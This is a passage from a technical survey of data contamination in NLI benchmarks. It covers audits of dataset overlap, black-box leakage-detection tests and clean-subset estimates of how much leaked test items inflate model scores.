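One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had fine-tuned its later models on the older tasks. The first two models have the same data cut-off date, October 2019, yet the CB score rose from 36% to 75% between them, so newer web pages cannot be the cause.

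But the "after" side of the NLI comparison has only one dataset, NLI4Wills, with 255 legal items, and much of the difference may come from the format of the models' answers. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label positive or negative, davinci scored 0.3% with no examples and 91.7% with a few, so it could evidently do the task once it was shown what kind of answer to give. On RTE, adding a few examples raised davinci's score from 29.6% to 50.5%. OPT, one of the open models, scored 2.0% on NLI4Wills, which is hardly possible for a model that answers with valid labels.

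To control for difficulty, Li and Flanigan compared the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each dataset and found no relation between accuracy and the dataset's year (*R*² = 0.001). However, fine-tuning also teaches a model the answer format, so this check cannot show whether the newer formats were harder for a model given only a prompt.

They also searched the small fine-tuning sets of two LLaMA descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's set contained 33 RTE-style entailment examples, and Vicuna was 10.6 points more accurate than LLaMA on RTE. But Vicuna also gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions for which the search found no examples, so the 33 examples may have had little to do with the RTE gain.

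Later work has made the before-and-after comparison look less reliable. Fu and colleagues cite a study of programming benchmarks in which models did not necessarily do worse on newer problems, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that scores on newer code can even be higher. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, compared 40 tasks from before and after the models' cut-off dates. Among tasks of similar difficulty, scores were not consistently higher on the older ones. With GPT-5, for example, the agent scored 61.8 on easy older tasks and 61.6 on easy newer ones. None of this work tested NLI, and agents differ greatly from the models of 2023, so these results are evidence against the method in general more than against the NLI figures.

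The idea that practice on a task raises scores has held up better. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. With the same amount of pre-training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each task, the newer models lost their advantage.

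Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also separated the effect of practice from that of memorised items. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models performed equally well when scored on which answer text they gave the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorising a question should help in either format, so familiarity with lettered options better explains the gap. Madaan and colleagues' SNLI prompt also has lettered options, so a model with more practice at them would probably gain there too, whether or not it had been trained on SNLI.

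Dates are of little use for SNLI itself. It came out in 2015, years before the data for any of these models was collected, so it could be in the training data of any of them.

### An audit of AfriXNLI

Benchmark items can also leak through another dataset that contains them. The NLI test AfriXNLI translates part of XNLI into 16 African languages and keeps the original English and French items. Each language has 450 development and 600 test items. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) wanted to use AfriXNLI to study when a small model should pass a hard item to a larger one, and first checked whether the models had already trained on its items. The three models were published classifiers that other people had fine-tuned for NLI: MiniLM (about 118 million parameters), mDeBERTa (about 278 million) and XLM-R-large (about 560 million).

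The audit had three steps, none of which requires access to the training data:

1. Match the new benchmark's pairs against the old one's evaluation splits. Of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English pairs, 1,047 occur word for word in XNLI's.
2. Read each model's card, the description that its developers publish with it. The cards for MiniLM and mDeBERTa report training on XNLI's development data. The card for XLM-R-large mentions NLI data in 15 languages without naming the splits.
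3. Score each model separately on the development and test items. A model that trained on only one of the two splits should do better on that one.

Ogunade found each step necessary. Matching strings shows that the benchmarks overlap but not which models this affects, and the cards do not make clear which splits XLM-R-large had seen. The table gives the accuracies from the third step, in per cent. XNLI also covers Swahili, so three of AfriXNLI's languages overlap with it. The last column gives the average accuracy on the test items of the other 15 languages.

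| Model | English dev | English test | French dev | French test | Swahili dev | Swahili test | 15 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 88.7 | 76.0 | 92.7 | 72.0 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 41.0 |
| mDeBERTa | 100.0 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 74.2 | 54.5 |
| XLM-R-large | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 52.3 |

MiniLM and mDeBERTa score 11 to 27 points lower on the test set than on the development set, as their model cards would suggest. XLM-R-large shows no drop and labels all 600 English test items correctly.

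Ogunade treats it as established that AfriXNLI reuses XNLI's items, based on AfriXNLI's documentation and the string match, and that MiniLM and mDeBERTa were trained on the development items, based on the model cards and the gap in scores. The claim that XLM-R-large was trained on XNLI's test items is only an inference from its behaviour, and Ogunade does not rely on it.

The drop from 100% in English to 52.3% in the other 15 languages is weaker evidence for this inference than it looks, because the languages differ in difficulty. The 15 include Ewe, Twi and Wolof, which have far less text for models to learn from. mDeBERTa, which has no documented exposure to the test items, also drops from 89.0% to 54.5%. Among the 15, the two larger models differ by up to 22 points on a single language, and neither is consistently ahead.

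Comparing the two models partly avoids this problem. On the 15 languages, XLM-R-large is 2.2 points behind, a difference that could be chance. On the test items in the overlapping languages, it is ahead by 11.0 points in English, 12.8 in French and 23.6 in Swahili. It could be better at those three languages, but a perfect score is suspicious in itself, because NLI labels record a majority opinion that careful people often do not share. Exposure to the test items is by far the most likely explanation for XLM-R-large's scores, though nobody has documented it.

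### Using the gap on SNLI

A gap between development and test scores is cheap to measure, and on SNLI even a small one would be visible. If a model has the same true accuracy *a* on both splits, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₁ + *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₂ ).

With *a* = 0.88 and SNLI's 9,842 development and 9,824 test items, this is just under half a point, so a gap of more than about one point is unlikely to be chance. With the same *a* and AfriXNLI's 450 and 600 items, the gap would have to be about four points. The formula accounts only for chance, so a larger gap could also mean that one split is slightly harder than the other.

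The method works only when a model has trained on one split and not the other. XLM-R-large has no gap, and neither would a model that had never trained on XNLI, so only its extremely high scores indicate that it trained on the data. SNLI's splits come in one download, so a model trained on the complete dataset would probably have trained on both and show no gap. MNLI suits the method better because its test labels are private. A leaked copy would normally include the validation labels but not the test labels, so an evaluator who can obtain a score on the test set can compare the two splits properly.

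### Leakage through translation

Ogunade dropped English, French and Swahili from the rest of the study, and warns against using them as high-resource controls for models that trained on XNLI. A researcher who did so might report that a model does very well in English and badly in Hausa, when part of the difference comes from the model having trained on the English answers.

The other 15 languages are not entirely clean either. The models had probably never seen the Hausa or Zulu sentences, but they had trained on some of the same pairs in other languages. Since a translated item keeps the label of its original, a model that represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways might reuse the answer it learned in another language. A translated SNLI would have the same problem.

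How much this adds is unknown, because Ogunade had no untainted African-language NLI benchmark of similar coverage to compare with, and lists this as a limitation. The gap between development and test accuracy could also help estimate the effect. mDeBERTa trained on the development pairs in other languages, so if answers carry across languages, it should do better on the Hausa development items than on the Hausa test items. The audit gives only test accuracy for those 15 languages, but the benchmark and the models are public, so anyone could run the comparison.

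## Testing a model whose training data are closed

Ogunade could audit AfriXNLI partly because the developers of two of the models had published which data they used. Developers of leading models rarely do. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024, they found that the developers had not disclosed the training data for any of them. An evaluator who suspects leakage in such a model has to look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.

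Some tests for leakage use only the text that a model writes, so they work on any chatbot. Others use the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text the evaluator supplies. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights, but companies that host models often withhold them. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis queried four hosted models in November 2026, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned probabilities for the most likely answer words, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned none. Most tests that use probabilities need those of the premise and hypothesis, so probabilities for answer words are not enough.

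### Completing an item from memory

*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) introduced a test based on a "guided instruction". This prompt names the dataset and split, gives the model the first sentence of an item and its label, and asks for the second sentence word for word. A control prompt leaves out the dataset and split names. For the item about the dogs, the two prompts would contain the following:

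| Part of the prompt | Guided prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sentence 1 is from the test split of SNLI | Not mentioned |
| Task | Write Sentence 2 exactly as it is in the dataset | Write a Sentence 2 that fits the label |
| Sentence 1 | Two dogs are running through a field. | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Label | Entailment | Entailment |
| Sentence 2 | Left blank | Left blank |

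A model that has stored the item should answer the guided prompt with "There are animals outdoors.", while one that has not might write something else that fits the label equally well, such as "Two dogs are outside". This item would be a poor choice for a real test because it comes from the crowdworkers' instructions in the SNLI paper. A model could have learned it from the paper without training on the test file.

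Golchin and Surdeanu used ten random items from each split and tried two ways of deciding whether the split had leaked. The first measures how much the completions from each prompt overlap with the real sentence, for instance with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This method flags the split if the guided prompt's completions score significantly higher. The second uses GPT-4 to judge the guided completions and flags the split if at least one is an exact match or at least two are near-exact.

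The tests covered the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, including RTE and WNLI but not SNLI. The table gives the results for the RTE and WNLI validation splits.

| Model | Dataset | ROUGE-L, control prompt | ROUGE-L, guided prompt | Flagged by the GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | RTE | 0.31 | 0.34 | No |
| GPT-4 | WNLI | 0.36 | 0.63 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | RTE | 0.23 | 0.31 | No |
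| GPT-3.5 | WNLI | 0.32 | 0.42 | No |

The judge also flagged GPT-4 on the training splits of both datasets. Both models are more than three years old, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but the details show how the test can go wrong on NLI.

In WNLI, the second sentence usually repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. In one item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the premise ends "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly completed the item with "The cat waited at the top." when given the label "entailment", but wrote "The dog waited at the top." when given the wrong label. Golchin and Surdeanu use this example to show that including the label matters. But it also shows that a model could produce an exact match just by knowing how WNLI items are constructed and working out what the pronoun refers to.

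Near-exact matches are even weaker evidence. An RTE premise reports that Nicolas Cage's new son and Superman are both named Kal-el. The dataset's hypothesis is "Nicolas Cage's son is called Kal-el", and GPT-4 wrote "Nicolas Cage's new son is named Kal-el". The judge and the human experts both counted this as near-exact, but it is an obvious sentence to write when asked for an entailment. Many SNLI hypotheses are just as predictable. If a model has a 5% chance of producing the exact wording of an item it has never seen, the chance of at least one exact match in ten items is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neutral items would make a better test, because their hypotheses add details that the premise does not suggest, such as puppies trying to catch a stick.

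The judge agreed with two human experts on 27 of the 28 combinations of model and split. However, the experts assessed the same completions by the same rule, so this agreement does not show how often the test is right about the training data. To check the test against known training data, Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 100 items each from RTE and two other datasets. Each of the three models then reproduced at least one item exactly. The extra training text suited the guided prompt unusually well because it named the dataset and split next to every item, whereas a copy of SNLI in a code repository might include neither name.

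Ten items are also too few to find a small leak. RedPajama, for example, contains 1.22% of SNLI's test set, so a random sample of ten test items would include at least one of the leaked ones only about 12% of the time.

### Guessing a masked word

Another test that needs only text hides a word of the item and asks the model to fill it in. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried this with Qwen3.8-27B, hiding one content word per item. At first the hidden word could also occur in the item's other sentence, and the model recovered 43% to 70% of the words on two-sentence tasks, mostly by copying. For example, if the evaluator hides "running" in "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", the model can find the word in the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then hid only words that occur nowhere else in the item, and recovery fell by about half.

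| Dataset | Recovered, any content word (%) | Recovered, no copying possible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 56.3 | 29.0 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 32.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 67.5 | 34.0 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 69.2 | 31.3 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 59.2 | 26.6 |

A rate of about 30% is not evidence of memorisation either, because language is predictable. Someone who has never seen SNLI could easily guess that the puppies are running to catch a stick. The recovery rate would suggest memorisation only if it were well above the rate on comparable items that the model cannot have seen. No dataset in the table stands out, but comparing them would not reveal memorisation if the model had memorised all of them to a similar degree.

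On SNLI, the hidden word should come from the hypothesis, because the premises are photo captions that the model could have memorised from another source.

### Scoring the least likely tokens

With access to token probabilities, an evaluator can measure how familiar a text is to the model without asking it to write anything. The simplest measure is the average log-probability of all the tokens, but easy sentences score well on this whether or not the model has trained on them. Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely, on the assumption that an unseen text contains more surprises. If *E* is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

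Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens *x*ₜ in *E*.

A later version, Min-K%++, also allows for how predictable the text was at each point. It replaces each token's log-probability with

*z*ₜ = (log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) − *μ*ₜ) / *σ*ₜ,

where *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the tokens the model might have produced there. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values. A token then counts as surprising only if it was unlikely compared with the alternatives, and a higher score suggests that the model has seen the text.

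Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated Min-K%++ for two open-weight models. OLMo 3 32B had its highest scores on the first two rounds of ANLI, at −1.07 and −1.03. It scored −1.49 on both RTE and ANLI's third round, and −1.88 on MNLI. The model had evidently been trained on the Wikipedia passages that the first two rounds use as premises, so its high scores there do not show that ANLI itself had leaked. A search of the OLMo 2 corpus had found most of these premises but very few of the long hypotheses. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern, scoring −1.79 and −1.84 on the same two rounds and −1.89 on MNLI.

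The same false alarm could occur with SNLI, because a model may have trained on Flickr30k's captions. An evaluator could avoid it by giving the model the whole item but scoring only the hypothesis tokens. But with K set to 20, only one token of a four- or five-token hypothesis would count, so the score for one item would be mostly noise. An average over thousands of hypotheses would be more stable, but the evaluator would still need to compare it with the average for new hypotheses in the same style.

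### Testing for the released order

The test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) has the best statistical foundation of these methods. It uses the order of the items in the released file. In many datasets this order is arbitrary, so a model would not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders unless it had trained on the file and learned which item follows which.

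The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. If it is true, and if the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its items was equally likely, then the log-probability of the whole file has the same distribution before and after shuffling. The evaluator joins the items into one long text, calculates its log-probability in the released order, and repeats this for *m* random orders. The p-value is

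*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the released one) / (*m* + 1).

If the released order beats each of 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. A much smaller p-value would need far more shuffles, and each requires running the whole dataset through the model again.

Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It divides the file into consecutive blocks, or shards, and shuffles the items only within each one. For shard *i* it calculates

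*s*ᵢ = log-probability in the released order − average log-probability over the shuffled orders,

and then uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the average of the *s*ᵢ is above zero. The released order no longer has to beat nearly every shuffle. It only has to do better than average in most shards.

To check that the test works, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets inserted. One was a sample of 1,000 MNLI items, inserted ten times. The simple version of the test gave *p* = 0.009 for MNLI, about the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles, and the sharded version gave 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The test failed to detect the three datasets inserted only once, with sharded *p*-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In further runs, it detected some datasets at two copies and became reliable at around four.

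Oren and colleagues also tested LLaMA 2, Mistral 7B and three other public models on eight benchmarks, none of them for NLI. They found weak signs of leakage for MMLU. The only other low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, and they note that this is at the boundary of significance given the number of comparisons.

A significant result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file only if the dataset is exchangeable, and SNLI as released is not. The three pairs a worker wrote for one caption normally follow each other in the file, so the same premise appears three times in a row. Any competent model would assign this order a higher probability than a random one, because it can copy the premise from the previous item. The unmodified test would probably flag every model. In their MNLI experiment, Oren and colleagues avoided such problems by shuffling the dataset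 before inserting it, which is not an option for a file that has been public since 2015.

An evaluator could instead keep each group of three pairs together and shuffle the groups. The groups might still be in some order, so the test would need a control model known not to have trained on SNLI. No large language model predates SNLI, so the evaluator can't choose a control by its date. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers and would also work for SNLI.

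The test also works only if the copy in the training data kept the released order. If a developer shuffled SNLI's rows before adding them to a fine-tuning mixture, the model could have trained on every test item and label without assigning a higher probability to the original order than to other orders.

### Adding examples and watching the model's confidence

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a test that compares a model's confidence in an item with and without another item from the same dataset placed before it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the model's confidence by showing the style and format. If the model has trained on the dataset, it has already learned the style, and the extra item tends to lower its confidence by disrupting what it has memorised.

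For each item *x*, the evaluator calculates the average log-probability of its tokens, first alone and then after a randomly chosen item. The difference is

Δ(*x*) = log-probability with the extra item − log-probability without it,

and the score for the dataset is the percentage of items for which Δ(*x*) is negative. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a red flag and one below 60% as no evidence of contamination. Scores in between are ambiguous. With 1,000 items, the standard error of the score is at most 1.6 points.

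CoDeC was validated on 13 models whose training data are known. Given one dataset that a model had trained on and one that it had not, CoDeC scored the first higher 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. The datasets included books, news, code, and mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, but no NLI datasets.

CoDeC needs some changes before use on SNLI. Zawalski and colleagues ignore the first ten tokens of each item because the switch from one text to another affects them, but the whole item about the dogs has only 11 words. Random selection could also put another pair with the same premise in front of an item. The model could then copy the premise, which would raise its confidence and lower the contamination score. In Zawalski and colleagues' most extreme demonstration, a dataset made of a single repeated text scored 0% even for models that had trained on it.

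Even a well-adapted version could not easily separate leakage of the test set from legitimate training. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the score also rose to a high level for MMLU questions the model had not seen. SNLI's training and test splits come from the same workers following the same instructions, so a model fine-tuned on the training split would probably score high on the test split too. Comparing the scores for the two splits might help. Qwen 2.5 scored 100% on the training split of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and 27% on its test split. This fits its developers' account that they trained on the training split and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split.

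Some scores depend more on the model than on the dataset. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and switch to a chat format. Very large models tend to score low. Llama-Nemotron-Nano, with 4 billion parameters, scored high on several benchmarks, while the 253-billion-parameter model in the same family stayed below 20% on all of them. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. But the two models had different training data, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the larger one had seen fewer benchmark items. Because scores can depend on the model in these ways, Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

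### Correcting the labels

Unlike the tests so far, a label-correction test shows directly whether a model recalls labels, the kind of memorisation that matters most for an NLI score. Every large dataset has some wrong labels. A model that has memorised the published labels should repeat these mistakes, while one that works out its answers should often disagree with them. The test needs only the model's ordinary answers and a second, more accurate set of labels.

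An example comes from word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three professional lexicographers review 363 suspicious items from a public benchmark. A label was changed only if at least two lexicographers independently chose the same new sense. This produced 211 corrections and left a benchmark of 4,861 items. The researchers then scored each system's existing answers against both the old and the new labels.

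| System | Corrected items where it gave the new label | Corrected items where it gave the old label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 |
| BEM | 95 | 79 |

GPT-5.5's result is less impressive than it looks because the model was used to select the items. Philippov and colleagues ran eight versions of GPT-5.5 and flagged an item for review when at least six disagreed with its label, so any item whose wrong label GPT-5.5 consistently repeated was left out. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer test because it came out after the items were selected. It gave the old label on only 8% of the corrected items, so it can hardly have been reciting the published answers to those items. The result cannot rule out recall elsewhere in the benchmark, because most of the 4,861 labels did not change, and on those a memorised answer looks the same as a reasoned one.

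The two older systems show why repeating a wrong label does not prove memorisation. ConSeC and BEM learned the task from other annotated texts, yet ConSeC gave the old label on 37% of the corrected items, probably because its training texts contained similar mistakes. When Philippov and colleagues had a frontier model relabel the main training corpus and then retrained these systems, their scores on unchanged test sets rose by several points. A model fine-tuned on SNLI's training split could likewise learn the annotators' habits and make the same errors on test items it had never seen.

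For SNLI, ChaosNLI can supply the second set of labels, because it has 100 new judgements per item. Only the 375 or so items where the new majority differs from the released label matter for the test, since a model scores the same on the others under both sets. Madaan and colleagues published accuracies that allow a rough version of this test. Llama 3.1 405B scored 2.7 points higher against the new majority than against the released labels. Since the changed items are about a quarter of the total, the model chose the new label on them about 11 points more often than the old one. The standard error is about 5 points, so this is modest evidence against recall as the main source of the model's answers.

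ChaosNLI's new majorities are not corrections in the same sense as the lexicographers' decisions. If 52 people choose "neutral" and 48 choose "entailment", a model that answers "entailment" has not made a mistake, let alone revealed a memorised label. A good test would use the full counts. Suppose the released label is "neutral", but 70 of the 100 new judges chose "entailment" and 28 chose "neutral". A person picked at random from the judges would repeat the released label 28% of the time. Averaging this share over all the changed items gives an expected rate for people who have not seen the labels. The statistic of interest is how far the model exceeds it:

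excess = share of changed items where the model gives the released label − average share of the new judges who gave it.

A large excess would suggest recall, though one would first have to rule out training on SNLI's training split. ChaosNLI is also public, so a model may have trained on its new judgements, which would reduce the excess and could hide recall of the original labels.

### How reliable the tests are

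Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and sorted the methods by their assumptions. They found eight kinds of assumption and tested three, all of them about token probabilities or how a model completes a text. The methods did poorly on pre-training data, and they suggest this is because large models may learn the overall distribution of their data without memorising most of the individual texts.

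They also warn about a common way of validating detectors, which uses Wikipedia articles from before a model's release as seen texts and later articles as unseen ones. The two groups describe different events, and a detector may detect that difference rather than whether the model saw the text. In other studies they cite, Min-K% performed close to chance when the seen and unseen texts both came from The Pile.

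This warning applies to CoDeC as well. The 99.9% figure comes from comparing whole datasets, which is easier than judging single texts, and most of the unseen datasets came from different sources and later dates than the seen ones. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can result from training on closely related text. To detect leaked SNLI test items, a method has to distinguish test items the model has trained on from unseen ones by the same annotators. The experiment in which unseen MMLU questions also scored high suggests that CoDeC may be weak at this.

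A positive result from one of these tests is therefore a reason to look further. It becomes convincing if the same test, under the same conditions, is negative for a control model or for new items, and other explanations, such as familiar captions or a predictable hypothesis, are unlikely.

A negative result is even harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced a text word for word only after training on it repeatedly. Larger models and longer prompts made this more likely, but SNLI premises make very short prompts. Models may also refuse to reproduce a dataset they have memorised. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an earlier method, which is to ask a chatbot to write out the first items of a split, and got no usable result for GPT-4 on any of the 14 splits. They think a safety filter against reproducing copyrighted text was the likely cause.

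A small calculation shows how little a negative result can mean. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that SNLI leaked or did not, and uses a test that detects 30% of leaks and gives false alarms 5% of the time. After a negative result, the probability of a leak is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42.

Suppose a test detects 30% of the models that trained on SNLI's test set and wrongly flags 5% of those that didn't. If the probability that a model trained on the test set is 50% beforehand, a negative result lowers it only to 42%, while a positive result raises it to 86%. These detection and error rates are invented. To calculate the real probabilities, researchers would first have to measure the rates on models known to have trained on SNLI's test set and on models known not to have. The first OLMo models would be good candidates for the first group, since their training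 corpus, Dolma, contains over 90% of SNLI's test items.

Leaks that escape detection may also distort scores less. Oren and colleagues could not detect datasets they inserted only once, but they cite earlier work in which a single copy barely changed a model's score on the benchmark.

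## Estimating how many points leakage adds

The number of points a leak adds to a score depends on how many test items leaked and how much more often the model gets them right as a result. An evaluator who has only proof of a leak therefore can't work out how many points to subtract.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a share *c* of a test set leaked. The model's accuracy on the leaked items is *r*, and without the leak it would have been *a*. If its accuracy on the other items is unaffected, then

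inflation = *c*(*r* − *a*).

The table gives this estimate for three leaks found by the corpus searches described earlier. The values of *a* are assumptions, and *r* is 100% throughout.

| Leak | *c* | *a* | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI in RedPajama | 1.22% | 90% | 0.12 |
| RTE in RedPajama | 67.47% | 85% | 10.1 |
| SNLI in Dolma | 90% | 90% | 9.0 |

A gain of 0.12 points is about 12 of SNLI's 9,824 test items, too few to notice. A gain of nine or ten points would be enough to reorder most model rankings.

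All three figures assume that the labels leaked along with the sentences, but the searches did not check this. If RedPajama contains RTE's sentence pairs without their labels, *r* should be close to *a* and most of the ten points disappear.

They also assume that the model has memorised every leaked label. If it has memorised the labels of only a random fraction *p* of the leaked items, the inflation falls to *cp*(1 − *a*). When *p* is 10%, the inflation on RTE falls from ten points to one.

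Finally, the estimates depend on the assumption that the leaked items are of average difficulty. If the model would have got all 122 SNLI items in RedPajama wrong without the leak, recalling them would add 1.2 points instead of 0.12. The assumption matters much less for a leak as large as Dolma's, because the leaked items are nearly the whole test.

The formula leaves out any effect of leakage on the items that did not leak. Training on some SNLI test items could also teach a model the dataset's format and the annotators' habits, which would raise its accuracy on the rest.

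Leakage can add more points to a weak model's score than to a strong one's. If the whole SNLI test set leaks, a model that would otherwise score 90% can gain at most ten points, while one that guesses at random could gain 67.

An evaluator can count *c* if the corpus is public, and can measure *r* by running the model. It is harder to obtain *a*, the accuracy the model would have had if the items had not leaked. Researchers either estimate it from other items in the same test or train a second model without the leak.

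### Comparing the full test set with its clean part

The cheaper approach is the clean-subset method. The evaluator searches the training data for every test item, flags those that match, and scores the model again on the rest. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the difference the estimated performance gain (EPG):

EPG = accuracy on the full test set − accuracy on the unflagged items.

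If the search flags exactly the leaked items, and the model's accuracy on the clean items is *b*, this works out as

EPG = *c*(*r* − *b*) = *c*(*r* − *a*) + *c*(*a* − *b*).

The first term is the inflation, and the second is the error from any difference in difficulty between the leaked and clean items. If half the test leaked without affecting the model's score, and that half was five points easier, the EPG would be 2.5 points.

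If the search for leaked items also flags harmless ones of average difficulty, the estimate is not biased, but the clean set shrinks and its score becomes noisier. A leaked item that the search misses stays in the clean set and raises the score that is supposed to be free of leakage.

That second mistake can hide a large leak. In the Dolma example, 90% of SNLI has leaked, and the model recalls every leaked item, which inflates its score by nine points. If the search finds only half of the leaked items, the unflagged part is 55% of the test set, and more than four-fifths of it has leaked. The model scores 99.0% on the full set and 98.2% on the unflagged part, so the EPG is only 0.8 points.

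The estimate also depends on the threshold for flagging an item. Singh and colleagues give each item a contamination score from 0 to 1, based on n-gram matches, and try many thresholds. For each threshold they compute

*z* = EPG / (*σ*/√*N*),

where *N* is the number of unflagged items and *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's results on the full benchmark. They then choose the threshold with the highest *z* for each model and benchmark. Dividing by the error term keeps them from choosing a threshold that leaves only a handful of clean items. Still, the largest of many noisy estimates will tend to be too high.

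The researchers tested this approach on 13 benchmarks, none of them for NLI, with four models from the first LLaMA family and three from Pythia, an open family trained on The Pile. Matches of eight tokens gave a better signal than longer ones. Counting only the longest matching run in each item also worked better than adding up short matches from unrelated documents. With that scoring method, they found significant gains in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three methods.

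Some estimates were large. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the EPG was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 18 on the programming benchmark HumanEval. On two commonsense benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, the search flagged up to about half the items, but the models showed no measurable gain. Singh and colleagues describe the method as correlational because nobody trained the same models without the flagged text.

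Meta used the method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 52% of Natural Questions counted as contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. For some other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, eight-token matches were so common that Meta could not get a good estimate of the effect.

### Early results for NLI datasets

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, made the clean-subset method well known. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark text before training, but a bug left much of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The company therefore measured how the remaining overlap affected GPT-3's scores. It flagged an NLI item if the item shared a single run of 13 words with any training document.

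Wei and colleagues followed the same procedure for FLAN. The table shows both sets of results, with accuracies in per cent. A positive EPG means the model did worse on the clean items.

| Model | Dataset | Clean items | Full set | Clean only | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | ANLI, round 1 | 800 of 1,000 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 | ANLI, round 2 | 823 of 1,000 | 34.0 | 35.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-3 | ANLI, round 3 | 1,004 of 1,200 | 40.2 | 40.5 | −0.3 |
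| GPT-3 | RTE | 256 of 277 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 | CB | 52 of 56 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 1.6 |
| FLAN | ANLI, round 1 | 14 of 1,000 | 48.1 | 57.1 | −9.0 |
| FLAN | ANLI, round 2 | 21 of 1,000 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 |
| FLAN | ANLI, round 3 | 718 of 1,200 | 44.2 | 45.3 | −1.1 |
| FLAN | RTE | 183 of 277 | 84.1 | 84.2 | −0.1 |
| FLAN | CB | 53 of 56 | 41.1 | 41.5 | −0.4 |

Neither analysis included SNLI or MNLI. GPT-3's figures show no sign of inflation on the datasets its analysis did include. In ANLI's first round, the model scored 40.5% on the 200 flagged items and 35.9% on the others, but that gap could easily be due to chance, and in the second round it scored lower on the flagged items. The 1.6 points on CB come from four flagged items, all of which GPT-3 got right.

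GPT-3 scored between 29% and 41% on the flagged ANLI items, whereas a model that had stored their labels and could use them would score close to 100%.

FLAN's swings of nine and five points could easily be chance, because with only 14 clean items the standard error is about 13 points and a single answer moves the score by seven. So few items were clean because ANLI's premises come from Wikipedia. The search for *GLaM* (2021), another large Google model, also left few clean items, flagging 96% of ANLI's first round and 97% of its second.

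*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the T0 paper, reports a search of C4 for long strings from ANLI that found matches for 337 of 1,000 premises but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses. For RTE, 156 of 3,000 hypotheses (5.2%) matched.

A smaller model described in *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) had positive EPGs on two NLI datasets, 0.7 points on RTE and 1.5 on CB. Here the overlap was with the datasets used to train the model for its tasks. The search flagged only 12.5% of CB, about seven items, so this is also weak evidence.

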